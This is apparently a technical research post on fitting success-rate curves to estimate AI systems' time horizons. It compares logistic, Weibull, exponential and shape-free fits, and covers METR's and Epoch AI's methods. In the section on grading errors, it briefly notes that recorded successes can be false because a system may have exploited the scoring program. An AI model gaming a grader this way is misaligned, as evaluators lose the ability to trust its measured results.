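Claude Opus 4.6 was the system most sensitive to the choice of method. Across the methods METR considered reasonable, its 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of about 2. Compared with the standard likelihood fit, such alternatives lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. One would expect shifts in these directions if failures on easy tasks had made the standard curve too shallow.

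Moderate differences in the 50% and 80% horizons imply much larger differences at 99%. METR's standard estimates for Opus 4.6 are 12 hours at 50% and 70 minutes at 80%, and a logistic curve through them gives a 99% horizon of about 19 seconds. If the 50% horizon were 35% lower and the 80% horizon twice as long, the curve would give a 99% horizon of almost nine minutes. Those two extremes may come from different methods, so this gap is an outer bound on the disagreement.

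On held-out task families, least squares predicted less accurately than the shared-slope likelihood fit, even when METR scored the predictions by squared error. METR lists several other methods as close behind, including the standard fit, but neither least-squares variant is among them. Least squares keeps odd results on easy tasks from distorting the middle of the curve by ignoring nearly all results on those tasks, including the valid ones, so this robustness does not help estimate the 99% horizon.

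### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, introduced the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number for each AI system. They model the score of system m on benchmark b as

σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)),

where C_m is the system's capability, D_b the benchmark's difficulty and α_b its slope. This is the formula from item response theory with a whole benchmark in place of a single question. They estimated all three sets of parameters from 1,324 scores of 179 systems on 38 benchmarks, using ordinary least squares plus a penalty on large parameter values.

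It is therefore hard to tell how capable a system is from a score near 100%. On WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning whose slope the paper fixes at 1, predicted scores of 99% and 99.9% correspond to capabilities 2.3 units apart. The best systems improved by about 0.55 units a year, so they would take about four years to cover that gap. Predicting one of these scores when the other is correct adds 0.000081 to the squared error, while the fit's mean squared error was 0.0098, about 120 times as much.

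Scores near zero cause a similar problem for difficulty estimates. If every system scores 2% on a new benchmark, a difficulty estimate that is far too high adds at most 0.0004 (0.02²) to the squared error of each score, while one that is far too low can add as much as 0.96. Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most of the scores lie on the flat part of the curve. The difference in penalty would explain an error in that direction.

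They also tried replacing the logistic curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%. The line's mean squared error was 0.0095 and the logistic curve's was 0.0098. The errors were this close even though the line predicts a score of 100% for every system above a certain capability, while the logistic curve never quite reaches 100%. Under log loss, one wrong answer from a system with a predicted score of 100% would have ruled the line out by making its loss infinite.

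This insensitivity does limited harm to a capability index, because a system that scores 99% on an old benchmark may score 50% on a newer one, which then determines its estimated capability. Scores near the limits can also reflect faulty questions or guessing rather than capability. Estimating a 99% horizon, however, requires results on very easy tasks, and results on harder tasks can't replace them.

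The LessWrong post *a benchmark is a sensor* estimates how much precision is lost near 0% and 100%. It divides the typical error on each benchmark by the steepness of the curve at the observed score. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, a score of 50% implies an index of 161.6 ± 0.75, and a score of 95% implies 176 ± 4. For comparison, GPT-5's index is 150. Like least squares, the calculation assumes that errors are equally large at every score. If errors instead shrank near 0% and 100%, as they do for pass-or-fail results, the margin at 95% would be about 1.7.

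Epoch AI has since adopted a noise model of this kind. Álvarez and Barry (2026) announced the change on 4 November in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* page, the standard deviation of a score is now proportional to √(μ(1 − μ)), where μ is the expected score. At an expected score of 99%, the standard deviation is a fifth of its value at 50%, so the new fit gives much more weight to small gaps near 0% and 100%.

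The new method uses a beta distribution, which cannot produce exactly 0 or 1, so Epoch AI clips scores to the range from 0.001 to 0.999. The log-likelihood contains the term ln(1 − score), which is −6.9 for a perfect score clipped to 0.999 and would be −9.2 with a limit of 0.9999. On ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles with a slope of 0.21, an expected score of 99.9% corresponds to an index 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, and 99.99% to one 44 points above it. Within two weeks of the change, Tim H (2026) objected in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the choice of limit affects the published index. Epoch AI includes only systems with at least four scores between 10% and 90%, which should limit the effect, but the fit still uses those systems' clipped scores.

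## How unexpected failures on easy tasks bend a likelihood fit

Failures on easy tasks can change the whole curve in a maximum likelihood fit, whereas least squares nearly ignores them. Suppose a curve predicts 99.9% success on some very easy tasks and the system achieves only 90%. Compared with predicting 90%, this adds about 0.37 per attempt to the log loss but only 0.0098 to the squared error. Predicting 50% for the same tasks would add about as much log loss as predicting 99.9%.

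METR's curve has two parameters, so the fit can lower its predictions for the easiest tasks only by moving the whole curve towards shorter tasks or making it shallower. Results on medium-difficulty tasks keep the curve from moving far, so it mostly becomes shallower.

In the earlier example with 1,250 attempts, the system succeeded in all 250 attempts at two-minute tasks. Suppose that 25 of them had failed and all other results had stayed the same. Here are the maximum-likelihood fits to both versions, with and without the 30-hour tasks:

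| Successes at 2 minutes | Longest tasks | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 of 250 | 30 hours | 10.0 hours | 123 minutes | 3.2 minutes |
| 225 of 250 | 30 hours | 10.5 hours | 50 minutes | 9 seconds |
| 250 of 250 | 10 hours | 9.5 hours | 124 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| 225 of 250 | 10 hours | 19 hours | 47 minutes | 1.6 seconds |

The failures on easy tasks more than halve the fitted 80% horizon and shorten the 99% horizon from minutes to seconds. The fitted 50% horizon barely changes if the suite includes 30-hour tasks, but it doubles if the suite ends at ten hours, even though the system still fails half of its attempts at ten-hour tasks.

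Unexpected failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower. In log-odds the curve is a straight line, and as it flattens it turns about a point near the middle of the data. The shallower line crosses 50% at a longer task length if the success rate at that point is above 50%, and at a shorter one if it is below. A system that passes most of the tasks in a suite has a turning point above 50%, so failures on easy tasks raise its 50% horizon. They lower its 80% horizon if the success rate at the turning point is below 80%.

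### METR's experiment with Claude Opus 4.6

In a March 2026 research note, METR ran this experiment in reverse, changing every result on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success and refitting the curve for Claude Opus 4.6. The altered results are strictly better than the real ones, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

Better results lower the 50% horizon because the fit no longer has to allow for failures on very short tasks and can be much steeper. METR's figures imply that the two curves cross at a task length of about five and a half hours, where both predict a success rate of about 61%. The steeper curve predicts higher success on tasks shorter than that and lower success on longer ones, so it reaches 50% at a shorter task length. The three-hour difference between the horizons reflects no new evidence about long tasks, because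 only results on tasks of 15 minutes or less changed.

The horizons at the ends of the curve change much more. The extrapolated 99% horizon is 19 seconds with the real results and about five minutes with the altered ones, while the 1% horizon is about 27,000 hours with the real results and about 1,000 with the altered ones. The failures on short tasks therefore add more than a decade of full-time work to the 1% estimate for Opus 4.6.

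Opus 4.6 was the only system whose 50% horizon fell substantially. METR thinks this is probably because it was closest to the end of the suite, where few tasks constrain the right-hand side of the curve. Leaving out the 34 publicly available tasks lowered its 50% horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because these include the five RE-Bench problems, on which it scored very well. Adding long tasks makes the estimate steadier. When METR (2026) increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

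Extra successes on long tasks can also make the curve shallower, so that it predicts more failures on short tasks even if the system has none. In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) points out that a system can lower its 80% horizon this way, by improving on tasks that it completes 20% of the time.

### The penalty that METR removed

The penalty on large slopes that METR removed on 3 March 2026 had also made its curves too shallow. According to the research note, the program had maximized

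C × (weighted log-likelihood) − β², with C = 10.

For weak systems, which fail most of the tasks, the turning point is below 50%, so the penalty tended to lower the 50% horizon. For strong systems, the penalty raised the 50% horizon, so the correction lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. The effect on 80% horizons was larger for earlier systems. METR's code still contains the penalty, but setting C = 100,000 makes its effect negligible.

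Pulling slopes towards zero is hard to justify, because a slope of zero would mean that a task's length has no effect on success. METR thought it more sensible to pull each system's slope towards the average slope. Predictions on held-out task families kept improving as METR strengthened this pull, so it adopted the shared slope.

### When the slope has no finite estimate

Some penalty can still be necessary, because without one the best slope is sometimes infinite. Suppose a system passes every attempt at tasks of up to four hours and fails every attempt at tasks of six hours or more, with no tasks in between. If h lies between four and six hours, a steeper curve always fits better, and the log loss approaches zero without reaching it. Statisticians call this separation. Albert and Anderson showed that finite maximum-likelihood estimates exist only if the data do not separate, as *An investigation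 of penalization and data augmentation to improve convergence* explains. A single failure on a two-minute task would make the best slope in this example finite.

Software usually returns a number anyway, but *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion* notes that this number is typically extreme and rather arbitrary, and that it depends on settings such as the rule for when the program stops iterating. *Caveats on Using Firth's Penalization in the Model‐Based Regression Standardization* notes that the standard errors also grow towards infinity.

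Some bootstrap resamples may be separated even if the full data set is not. Discarding them would be a mistake. *No rationale* shows in simulations that removing separated data sets greatly changes the apparent bias and the width of confidence intervals, even when only about 5% of the data sets are separated.

Firth's method, a common solution, multiplies the likelihood by the square root of the determinant of the Fisher information, which measures how precisely the data determine the parameters. As the slope goes to infinity, all predictions approach 0 or 1 and this determinant goes to zero, so the fitted slope stays finite. For a two-parameter curve, the method has the same effect as adding a total of one success and one failure to the data, divided among the tasks according to their influence on the fit.

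Two extra attempts hardly matter in the middle of a curve fitted to more than a thousand, but they can matter for rare outcomes. If a system succeeds in 2 of 1,000 attempts at very hard tasks, a Firth fit to those attempts predicts about 3 successes, which is 50% too many. For this reason, the protocol in *Evaluating variable selection methods for multivariable regression models* uses Firth's method only when the data separate, and adds a correction to the intercept that removes the bias in the predictions.

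Evaluators could also add tasks until the separation disappears. *Bring More Data!* reports that this works adequately but is less efficient than applying Firth's method to the original data. It would also be expensive for time horizons, because people would have to build each new task of about five hours and others would have to time themselves doing it.

### Ceilings and floors

A more direct remedy for failures on easy tasks is to let the curve level off below 100%. The general formula is

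p = c + (d − c) σ(β(ln h − ln t)).

Here c is the floor, the success rate on impossible tasks, and d is the ceiling, the success rate on trivial ones. METR's standard curve has c = 0 and d = 1. With other values, h is the human time at which the success rate is halfway between c and d.

A floor is useful when a system can succeed by guessing. On a multiple-choice question with four options, the floor, c, would be 0.25. Without it, a few lucky guesses on very hard questions flatten the curve, just as failures on very easy ones do. But a floor makes no sense for tasks where guessing can't succeed. With c = 0.001, the curve would give any system at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of completing a ten-year project.

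In one of its alternative fits, METR multiplied the logistic curve by d = 0.995. It took the value from research suggesting that people fail at trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts, and says it did not consider the choice carefully. This ceiling limits the log loss from a single failure to 5.3. It also weakens a failure's pull on the fit, especially on easier tasks. Where the logistic part of the formula gives 90%, the pull falls from 0.90 to 0.86, and where it gives 99.9%, the pull falls from almost 1 to 0.17.

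A ceiling on the predicted success rate solves only part of the problem if it is too high. If the system succeeds on 90% of easy tasks, predicting 99.5% still adds an average of 0.21 to the log loss per attempt, compared with predicting 90%. That is more than half of what predicting 99.9% adds.

Psychologists have dealt with the same problem for decades. In a typical experiment, an observer judges which of two stimuli is stronger, and the researcher fits a curve to the share of correct answers at each size of difference. Observers sometimes blink or press the wrong button, so they get even some of the easiest comparisons wrong. The standard formula is γ + (1 − γ − λ)F(x), where F is an S-shaped curve, γ is the guess rate and λ is the lapse rate. This is the formula above with c = γ and d = 1 − λ. Wichmann and Hill showed in 2001 that fixing λ at zero when observers do lapse biases the estimates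 of both the threshold (the midpoint of F) and the slope.

Researchers usually estimate the lapse rate, λ, from the data within narrow limits, often 0 to 0.06. *Enhancing simulations with intra-subject variability for improved psychophysical assessments* used an upper limit of 0.1 to allow for the greater inattention expected among elderly people and patients. These limits matter because a short test provides little information about the lapse rate. *Psychophysics with children* gave participants 16 very easy trials to check their attention, and most made no errors. One error corresponds to a lapse rate of 12.5% and two errors to 25%, so the smallest nonzero estimate the check could produce was above the usual limit.

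### Shared slopes and repeated attempts

Giving all systems the same slope protects against easy failures in a different way. The slope then depends on the results of every system, so one system's failures on short tasks have much less influence on it. METR's note gives horizons after a correction for noise in the human times, together with the size of that correction, from which one can work back to the uncorrected values for Opus 4.6. The 99% horizons in this table come from extending the fitted curves:

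| Fit for Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12 hours | 70 minutes | 19 seconds |
| Ceiling of 0.995 | 11.2 hours | 77 minutes | 11 seconds |
| Shared slope | 8.4 hours | 96 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Standard, all tasks under 15 minutes passed | 9 hours | over 2 hours | about 5 minutes |

The shared slope changes the 50% and 80% horizons much more than the ceiling does. But if Opus 4.6 really is less reliable on short tasks than other systems with a similar 50% horizon, the two-minute estimate of its 99% horizon is too long.

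Another remedy is to model repeated attempts at the same task as correlated. Suppose a curve predicts 99% and the system fails all six attempts at one task. If the attempts are independent, this has a probability of one in a trillion and a log loss of 27.6. But a system that misreads a task once will probably misread it again. METR therefore tried a beta-binomial model, which gives each task its own success probability, drawn from a beta distribution with mean p (the curve's prediction) and variance 0.1 × p(1 − p). Under this model, the probability of a second failure after the first is 11% rather than 1%, and the log loss for six failures drops to 12.0.

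The data support this kind of model. If attempts were independent and the shared-slope curves were right, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts in METR's data would be all successes or all failures. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% were. Their item response model estimates the correlation between attempts instead of fixing it in advance, and gives less weight to each attempt when a system has made many at the same task.

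### What a ceiling costs

With a floor and a ceiling, the p-horizon becomes

t_p = h((d − p)/(p − c))^(1/β),

and it exists only if p lies between c and d. For the ten-hour system with β = 0.8, adding a ceiling of 0.995 and leaving h and β alone shortens the 80% horizon only from 106 minutes to 103. It shortens the 99% horizon from 1.9 minutes to 48 seconds. The 99.9% horizon, which was 6 seconds, no longer exists, because the curve predicts that the system fails at least one attempt in 200 however short the task is.

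The ceiling lengthens the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 because refitting with it makes the curve slightly steeper. It shortens the 99% horizon because the ceiling alone accounts for half of the failures permitted at that level. If METR had set the ceiling at 0.99, the other end of the range suggested by research on human error, the fitted curve would never reach 99%, and Opus 4.6 would have no 99% horizon.

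The results seldom show whether success has a ceiling below 100% or a thick tail, where it keeps rising slowly towards 100% as tasks get shorter. METR's 66 single-step tasks, with six attempts each, give 396 attempts. A ceiling of 99.5% implies two failures among them on average, and a curve that has climbed to 99.9% implies 0.4. The probability of exactly one failure is about 27% in either case, so seeing one would not help tell them apart. Correlation between attempts weakens the comparison further. METR's test on held-out task families did not distinguish a ceiling from a thick tail either, because the fit with a ceiling predicted about as well as the standard fit.

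Errors on the easiest items are not enough to establish a ceiling. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* notes that such errors can also arise because the subject has low sensitivity or because the test contains no items that are easy enough. The paper includes lapse rates in its curves only if a formal model comparison justifies the extra parameters. *Trial-history biases in evidence accumulation can give rise to apparent lapses* adds that these errors can also occur when a subject's choices depend partly on earlier trials. In AI evaluations, a failure on a task rated at two minutes looks like a lapse if the task really takes an hour. METR found that noise in the human times consistently biases 80% horizons downwards, because these horizons are sensitive to long tasks rated too short.

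### Broken tasks and grading errors

An apparent ceiling can also come from the test. In *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation*, Duan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) fit the four-parameter formula to results on software-repair benchmarks, with a separate floor and ceiling for each task. They attribute the ceiling to the task and the test harness, the software that runs the system and checks its work. If the instructions omit something that the scoring program requires, even a perfect system will sometimes fail.

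Separate ceilings make it possible in principle to tell a broken task from an unreliable system. A broken task causes failures in many systems, including the strongest, while one system's lapses should be scattered over many tasks. Seeing this difference requires results from many systems, and two of the four benchmarks that Duan and colleagues used have results from only 14. If a scoring program wrongly rejects one correct answer in ten on a task, 14 flawless systems with one attempt each would have 1.4 failures on average, and about 23% of the time they would have none.

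According to METR's note on the limits of time horizons, estimating 99% horizons requires about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, with errors in far fewer than 1% of them. If broken tasks capped every system's success rate at 98%, every system's estimated 99% horizon would be zero, according to the note. A curve with a ceiling, or one flexible enough to follow the data, would give that result. A standard logistic curve always reaches 99% at some task length, so it would instead give a horizon of perhaps a few seconds, which looks like a measurement of the system but mostly reflects the broken tasks.

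METR removed some flawed tasks in version 1.1 of the suite, according to *METR Time Horizons*. It also tests each new system on a small separate set of tasks to find and fix spurious failures, and checks whether the system had a large enough budget of tokens, the units of text it reads and writes. These checks matter most for reliable systems. Suppose a system really fails once in 200 attempts at short tasks, and the scoring program wrongly rejects one correct answer in 50. Then about four out of five recorded failures are false.

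Strong systems fail so rarely on short tasks that reviewers could read the record of every failure. But if they correct only the false failures, the measured success rate will be too high, because some recorded successes are also false. A system may have exploited the scoring program, or the program may have missed a mistake. If a system really fails five of 1,000 attempts and two of those failures are recorded as successes, its measured success rate is 99.7% instead of 99.5%. Reviewers therefore need to check a sample of the successes too.

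## Curves that agree in the middle and disagree at the ends

Nearly all the fits so far have used a logistic curve, but other shapes match METR's results about as well. The different curves give similar horizons at 50% and 80% success but very different ones at 99% and 1%.

Survival analysis, the statistics of how long patients live and machines run, offers curves that model what happens during an attempt, which the logistic curve does not. It assumes an attempt can fail at any moment and describes it by its hazard, the rate of failure at a point in the task given no failure before it. Time is still measured in human time, so a hazard of 1% per minute means 1% for each minute a skilled person would need, however fast the AI system works.

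### Constant and changing hazards

The simplest survival curve has the same hazard throughout. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, fitted it to METR's original results. The curve is exponential:

p = 2^(−t/h).

The 50% horizon h is then a half-life, and doubling a task's length squares the probability of success. A system with a ten-hour horizon has a 6.7% chance of failing in each hour of the task, whether it is the first hour or the twentieth.

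Ord reasoned that a long task is a chain of subtasks, and failing any one of them fails the whole. If the chance of failure depends only on a subtask's length, an hour's work has the same chance of success whether it is counted as one task or as six ten-minute ones. The curve also has only one parameter, where the logistic curve has two, and Ord considered this simplicity an advantage. However, having only one parameter means that the 80% horizon must be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest system in METR's original paper, the estimates were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered that close enough, given the noise.

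The Weibull curve lets the hazard change as the task goes on:

p = 2^(−(t/h)^k).

When the shape parameter k is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is exponential. If k is above 1, the hazard rises during the task, as it would if small errors piled up until the system could no longer recover. If k is below 1, the hazard falls, as it would if most failures came from misreading the instructions at the start. With k = 0.6, the hazard 100 minutes into a task is about a sixth of the hazard one minute in.

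The Cauchy curve from METR's least-squares fits, ½ + arctan(x)/π with x = γ(ln h − ln t), has no comparable theoretical justification. It is appealing because its tails are thick enough to fit a few failures on easy tasks.

### How fast failures vanish on short tasks

When t is much shorter than h, each of the first three curves reduces to a simple power of t/h. The logistic failure rate is (t/h)^β divided by 1 + (t/h)^β, and the denominator is close to 1 for short tasks. For the other two, e^(−x) is close to 1 − x when x is small. The failure rate 1 − p is therefore approximately

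logistic: (t/h)^β

exponential: 0.69 (t/h)

Weibull: 0.69 (t/h)^k,

where 0.69 is ln 2. Making a short task ten times shorter divides its failure rate by 6.3 on a logistic curve with β = 0.8, by 10 on the exponential, and by 4 on a Weibull curve with k = 0.6. To get from 99% to 99.9% reliability, the tasks have to become about 18, 10 or 46 times shorter.

A Weibull curve with k = 0.8 would behave almost like the logistic curve with β = 0.8 on short tasks, but it would be too steep in the middle. At the 50% horizon, the success rate falls by β/4 for each unit of ln t on the logistic curve and by about 0.35k on the Weibull curve, so the slopes match when k is about 0.72β. A logistic slope of 0.8 thus corresponds to a Weibull shape of about 0.58, and with that shape the failure rate falls more slowly as tasks get shorter. Fitting the middle of the data therefore gives each family a different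 exponent on short tasks.

The Cauchy curve's failure rate falls much more slowly than the other curves' as tasks get shorter. On short tasks it is about 1/(πγ ln(h/t)), so halving it requires squaring the ratio h/t. If γ makes the curve as steep in the middle as a logistic with slope 0.8, a system with a 50% horizon of ten hours has a 90% horizon of 4.5 minutes and a 99% horizon of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ seconds.

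### One system, three curves

Here are the horizons of the ten-hour system under the other three curves:

| Success rate | Logistic, β = 0.8 | Exponential | Weibull, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 6 seconds | 52 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
| 99% | 1.9 minutes | 8.7 minutes | 0.5 minutes |
| 80% | 106 minutes | 193 minutes | 91 minutes |
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 10% | 156 hours | 33 hours | 74 hours |
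| 1% | 3,120 hours | 66 hours | 235 hours |
| 0.1% | 56,000 hours | 100 hours | 460 hours |

The logistic and Weibull curves are nearly impossible to tell apart in the middle. For tasks between 30 minutes and 30 hours, their predicted success rates differ by at most about three percentage points. The exponential curve is easier to distinguish, since at 30 hours it predicts a success rate of 12.5%, while the logistic curve predicts 29% and the Weibull 26%.

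The longest 99% horizon in the table is 17 times the shortest, even though the curves predict similar success rates. On two-minute tasks, the logistic curve predicts 99.0%, the exponential 99.8% and the Weibull 97.8%. Distinguishing between these rates takes far more attempts than METR has at that length.

The curves differ much more on long tasks. On the logistic curve, the success rate on very long tasks also follows a power law, so it shrinks slowly, while on the exponential curve it halves with every further ten hours. The task length at which a system succeeds once in a thousand attempts is about 28 years of full-time work on the logistic curve, less than three months on the Weibull curve, and two and a half weeks on the exponential curve.

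### Hamilton's fits and Ord's change of mind

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull and logistic curves to METR's public data. He estimated a Weibull shape parameter of about 0.37 for the human participants and between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading AI systems. The Weibull curve did better for seven systems and the logistic curve for another seven, on a criterion that balances fit against the number of parameters.

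The result persuaded Ord to abandon the constant hazard because k was significantly below 1 for every system. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, posted on 4 February 2026, Ord points out that a better fit alone would not have been enough, because the exponential is a special case of the Weibull and can never fit better. The estimates of k also changed little as systems improved. Newer systems had a lower hazard at every point in a task, but the hazard declined in much the same way.

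With the same 50% horizon, a lower k means more success on very long tasks and less on very short ones, so it is neither better nor worse in itself. Ord had expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have a human-like k, because its 50% horizon was outstanding and its 80% horizon was ordinary. The fit instead gave it a shape like that of other AI systems, which Ord found puzzling and thought might be noise.

Hamilton and Ord both warn that the two curves diverge at high reliability, but their figures do not match. Ord writes that the Weibull 99% horizon is one twentieth of the logistic one. Hamilton gives a factor of 10 and then a factor of 100, and labels both 99.9%; the first was presumably meant for 99%. The formulas show what these figures require. If the curves share a 50% horizon and are equally steep there, the logistic horizon is longer by the following factors:

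| Weibull shape k | Matching logistic slope β | Gap at 99% | Gap at 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.25 | 2.8 times | 5.7 times |
| 0.6 | 0.83 | 4.6 times | 13 times |
| 0.37 | 0.51 | 12 times | 68 times |
| 0.3 | 0.42 | 21 times | 180 times |

Hamilton's factors are about right for the human participants. Ord's factor of 20 requires a shape near 0.3, lower than any of the estimates. For AI systems, the curves differ by a factor of about 3 to 5 at 99% and 6 to 13 at 99.9%. The gap shrinks further if the curves agree at both 50% and 80%, as curves fitted to the same data tend to. With k = 0.6, they then differ by a factor of 2.2 at 99% and 4.4 at 99.9%. The choice between these two families therefore affects an AI system's 99% horizon less than either Hamilton or Ord warns, and no more than changing the logistic slope from 0.8 to 0.6 does.

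### METR's comparison on Claude Opus 4.6

METR's March 2026 research note compared a wider range of curves, though not the exponential. For Claude Opus 4.6, where the choice mattered most, this table sets the Weibull fit beside two of the logistic fits given earlier and extends all three to the 1% horizon:

| Fit for Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | 1% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
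| Logistic, own slope | 12 hours | 70 minutes | 19 seconds | 27,000 hours |
| Logistic, shared slope | 8.4 hours | 96 minutes | 2 minutes | 2,000 hours |
| Weibull | 11.2 hours | 68 minutes | 8 seconds | 510 hours |

The Weibull and standard logistic curves give 50% horizons that differ by less than 10% and 80% horizons that differ by about 3%. Their 99% horizons differ by a factor of more than two, and their 1% horizons by a factor of about 50. A constant hazard would fit this system very poorly. With a 50% horizon of 12 hours, it would put the 80% horizon at almost four hours, more than three times METR's estimate.

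In METR's test on held-out task families, the shared-slope logistic did best. The Weibull curve and a local regression were close behind, about level with the standard logistic. METR does not list the Cauchy curve among those that came close.

This test gives little evidence of how accurate the curve is at its ends. When METR leaves out a family of two-minute tasks, other tasks of about two minutes remain in the fit, so the test only measures interpolation between known points. A stricter test would leave out every task shorter than, say, five minutes and predict those results from the longer tasks alone. Reading a 99% horizon off a curve fitted mostly to harder tasks is closer to this kind of prediction.

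Correcting for noise in the human times brings the curves closer together, but again mainly in the middle. METR added random noise to the task lengths, recorded how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. The corrected 50% horizons for Opus 4.6 range only from 6 hours 49 minutes with the Weibull curve to 7 hours 51 minutes with the shared-slope logistic. Extending the three corrected curves still gives 99% horizons between 40 seconds and two minutes, and 1% horizons between about 120 and 2,900 hours. METR stresses that the correction is very uncertain, because adding a similar amount of noise sometimes left the 50% horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it.

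The 50% horizon, in contrast, can be estimated with almost no curve fitting. The LessWrong post *How to game the METR plot* reproduced the upward trend in METR's horizons using a logistic curve with a fixed slope of 0.7 and only each system's overall accuracy, not which tasks it had passed. The trend is therefore robust, but it also contains almost no information about the shape of the success curve.

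### Fits without a fixed shape

An analyst who trusts none of these formulas can let the data determine the curve's shape, and METR tried several ways of doing so. Isotonic regression assumes only that success never rises with task length. Where longer tasks have a higher success rate than shorter ones, it assigns both groups their average, so the curve descends in steps. A monotone spline joins smooth pieces of curve under the same restriction. Local regression, or LOESS, allows the curve to rise as well as fall. It fits a separate straight line around each task length, using the nearest half of the tasks and giving the closest ones the most weight.

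In *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons*, Gulyas (2026) argues for the isotonic fit because success may level off quickly on easy tasks and decline slowly on hard ones, which a symmetric logistic curve cannot show. Over 18 AI systems, the isotonic fit had a squared error of 0.1115 on held-out data, compared with 0.1212 for the logistic curve, and a log loss of 0.368, compared with 0.376. Isotonic regression did less well in METR's test, and METR does not list it among the methods close to the best. One possible reason is that METR held out whole task families. If near-copies of a held-out task stay in the fitting data, the most flexible curve gains the most from them.

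The staircase also makes individual horizons erratic, because a horizon jumps when the edge of a step moves. Gulyas therefore refits the curve to many resampled data sets and takes the horizons from the median curve. Even so, the 50% horizon is only 1.4 times the 80% horizon for Gemini 3 Pro, but 19 times for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A logistic curve would need a slope of nearly 4 to reproduce the first ratio and less than 0.5 to reproduce the second.

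### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

The Claude 3.5 Sonnet figures are less odd than they look. Its 80% horizon in Gulyas's fit is 2.4 minutes and its 50% horizon is 45 minutes, and between the two lies the stretch where Nguyen and Fithian found that human time hardly affects difficulty. In symbols, their Model 1 is

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α_j − β f(log₂ t),

where α_j is the ability of system j and f is a monotone spline that all systems share. METR had fitted a separate spline to each system, and Nguyen and Fithian think this is probably why splines did not do better in METR's tests. A single system's results are too noisy to determine a flexible curve, but the results of all 26 together are enough to reveal the bend.

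Because of the flat stretch, a rise in the 50% horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was a much smaller improvement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. For some systems in this range, the new estimates lie outside METR's original 95% intervals. *How to game the METR plot* had already objected that the straight line looked right only for tasks lasting between one second and one minute, and that something else was happening beyond that.

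A strong system's curve has to cross this stretch between 50% and 99%. If the stretch were completely flat, every horizon below it would be 15 times shorter than on a straight line with the same slope elsewhere. For the ten-hour system, the 99% horizon would drop from 1.9 minutes to about 8 seconds with a slope of 0.8, or from 6.1 minutes to 24 seconds with a slope of 1. Such a bend would barely change the fit for current systems, which mostly succeed on these tasks, but it would matter more than the choice between a logistic and a Weibull curve.

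### Why shape-free fits stop where the data stop

A fit that takes its shape from the data leaves the curve undetermined where there are no data. Isotonic regression implies that success on tasks longer than 30 hours is no higher than on the longest tasks tested, but not how much lower it is. If a system completes 30% of the longest tasks, the fitted step function ends at 30% and gives no estimate of the system's 20% or 1% horizon.

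The easy end is little better, because a single failure can decide whether a system has a 99% horizon. If the few failures among the 396 attempts at METR's single-step tasks happen to fall on the shortest tasks, isotonic regression merges all these tasks into one step. With three failures, the step is at 99.2% and the system has a 99% horizon somewhere at the end of it, but with four, the step is at 98.99% and the system has no 99% horizon. Gulyas gives horizons only at 50% and 80%.

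Local regression and splines also rely on an assumption to produce numbers beyond the data. Local regression extends the last straight line, which eventually passes 100% or 0%. The natural spline that Nguyen and Fithian use continues in a straight line beyond its outermost tasks, at whatever slope it has there. They see no reason why tasks longer than 30 hours should follow the same line, and sketch a case in which difficulty levels off and then climbs steeply. Even finding the 50% point can require extrapolation. When METR added noise to the task lengths for Opus 4.6, the local regression sometimes stayed above 50% across the whole range of the suite.

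### Can a story about failure choose the curve?

The data don't determine which curve is right at very low and very high success rates, so one might choose the curve whose assumptions about how AI systems fail are most plausible. Ord slightly favours the Weibull over the logistic for this reason, but calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

A hazard that falls during the task is plausible, but it doesn't help choose between the logistic and Weibull curves, because both can have one. Differentiating the logistic curve gives a hazard of (β/t)(1 − p), which falls throughout the task whenever β is at most 1. With β = 0.8, it falls in proportion to t^(−0.2) early on and to 1/t late in a very long task. The Weibull hazard with k = 0.6 falls in proportion to t^(−0.4) throughout the task. Choosing between the curves would require knowing how fast the hazard falls in the first seconds and after the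 first hundred hours, and no account of misread instructions or accumulating errors is that specific. Taken literally, both curves also make the hazard infinite at the very start of a task.

Another argument for thicker tails is that real systems plausibly make occasional random errors even on trivial tasks. The Weibull curve also approaches 100% as tasks get shorter, only more slowly, so if these errors occur at a fixed rate however easy the task is, the curve would need a ceiling below 100%.

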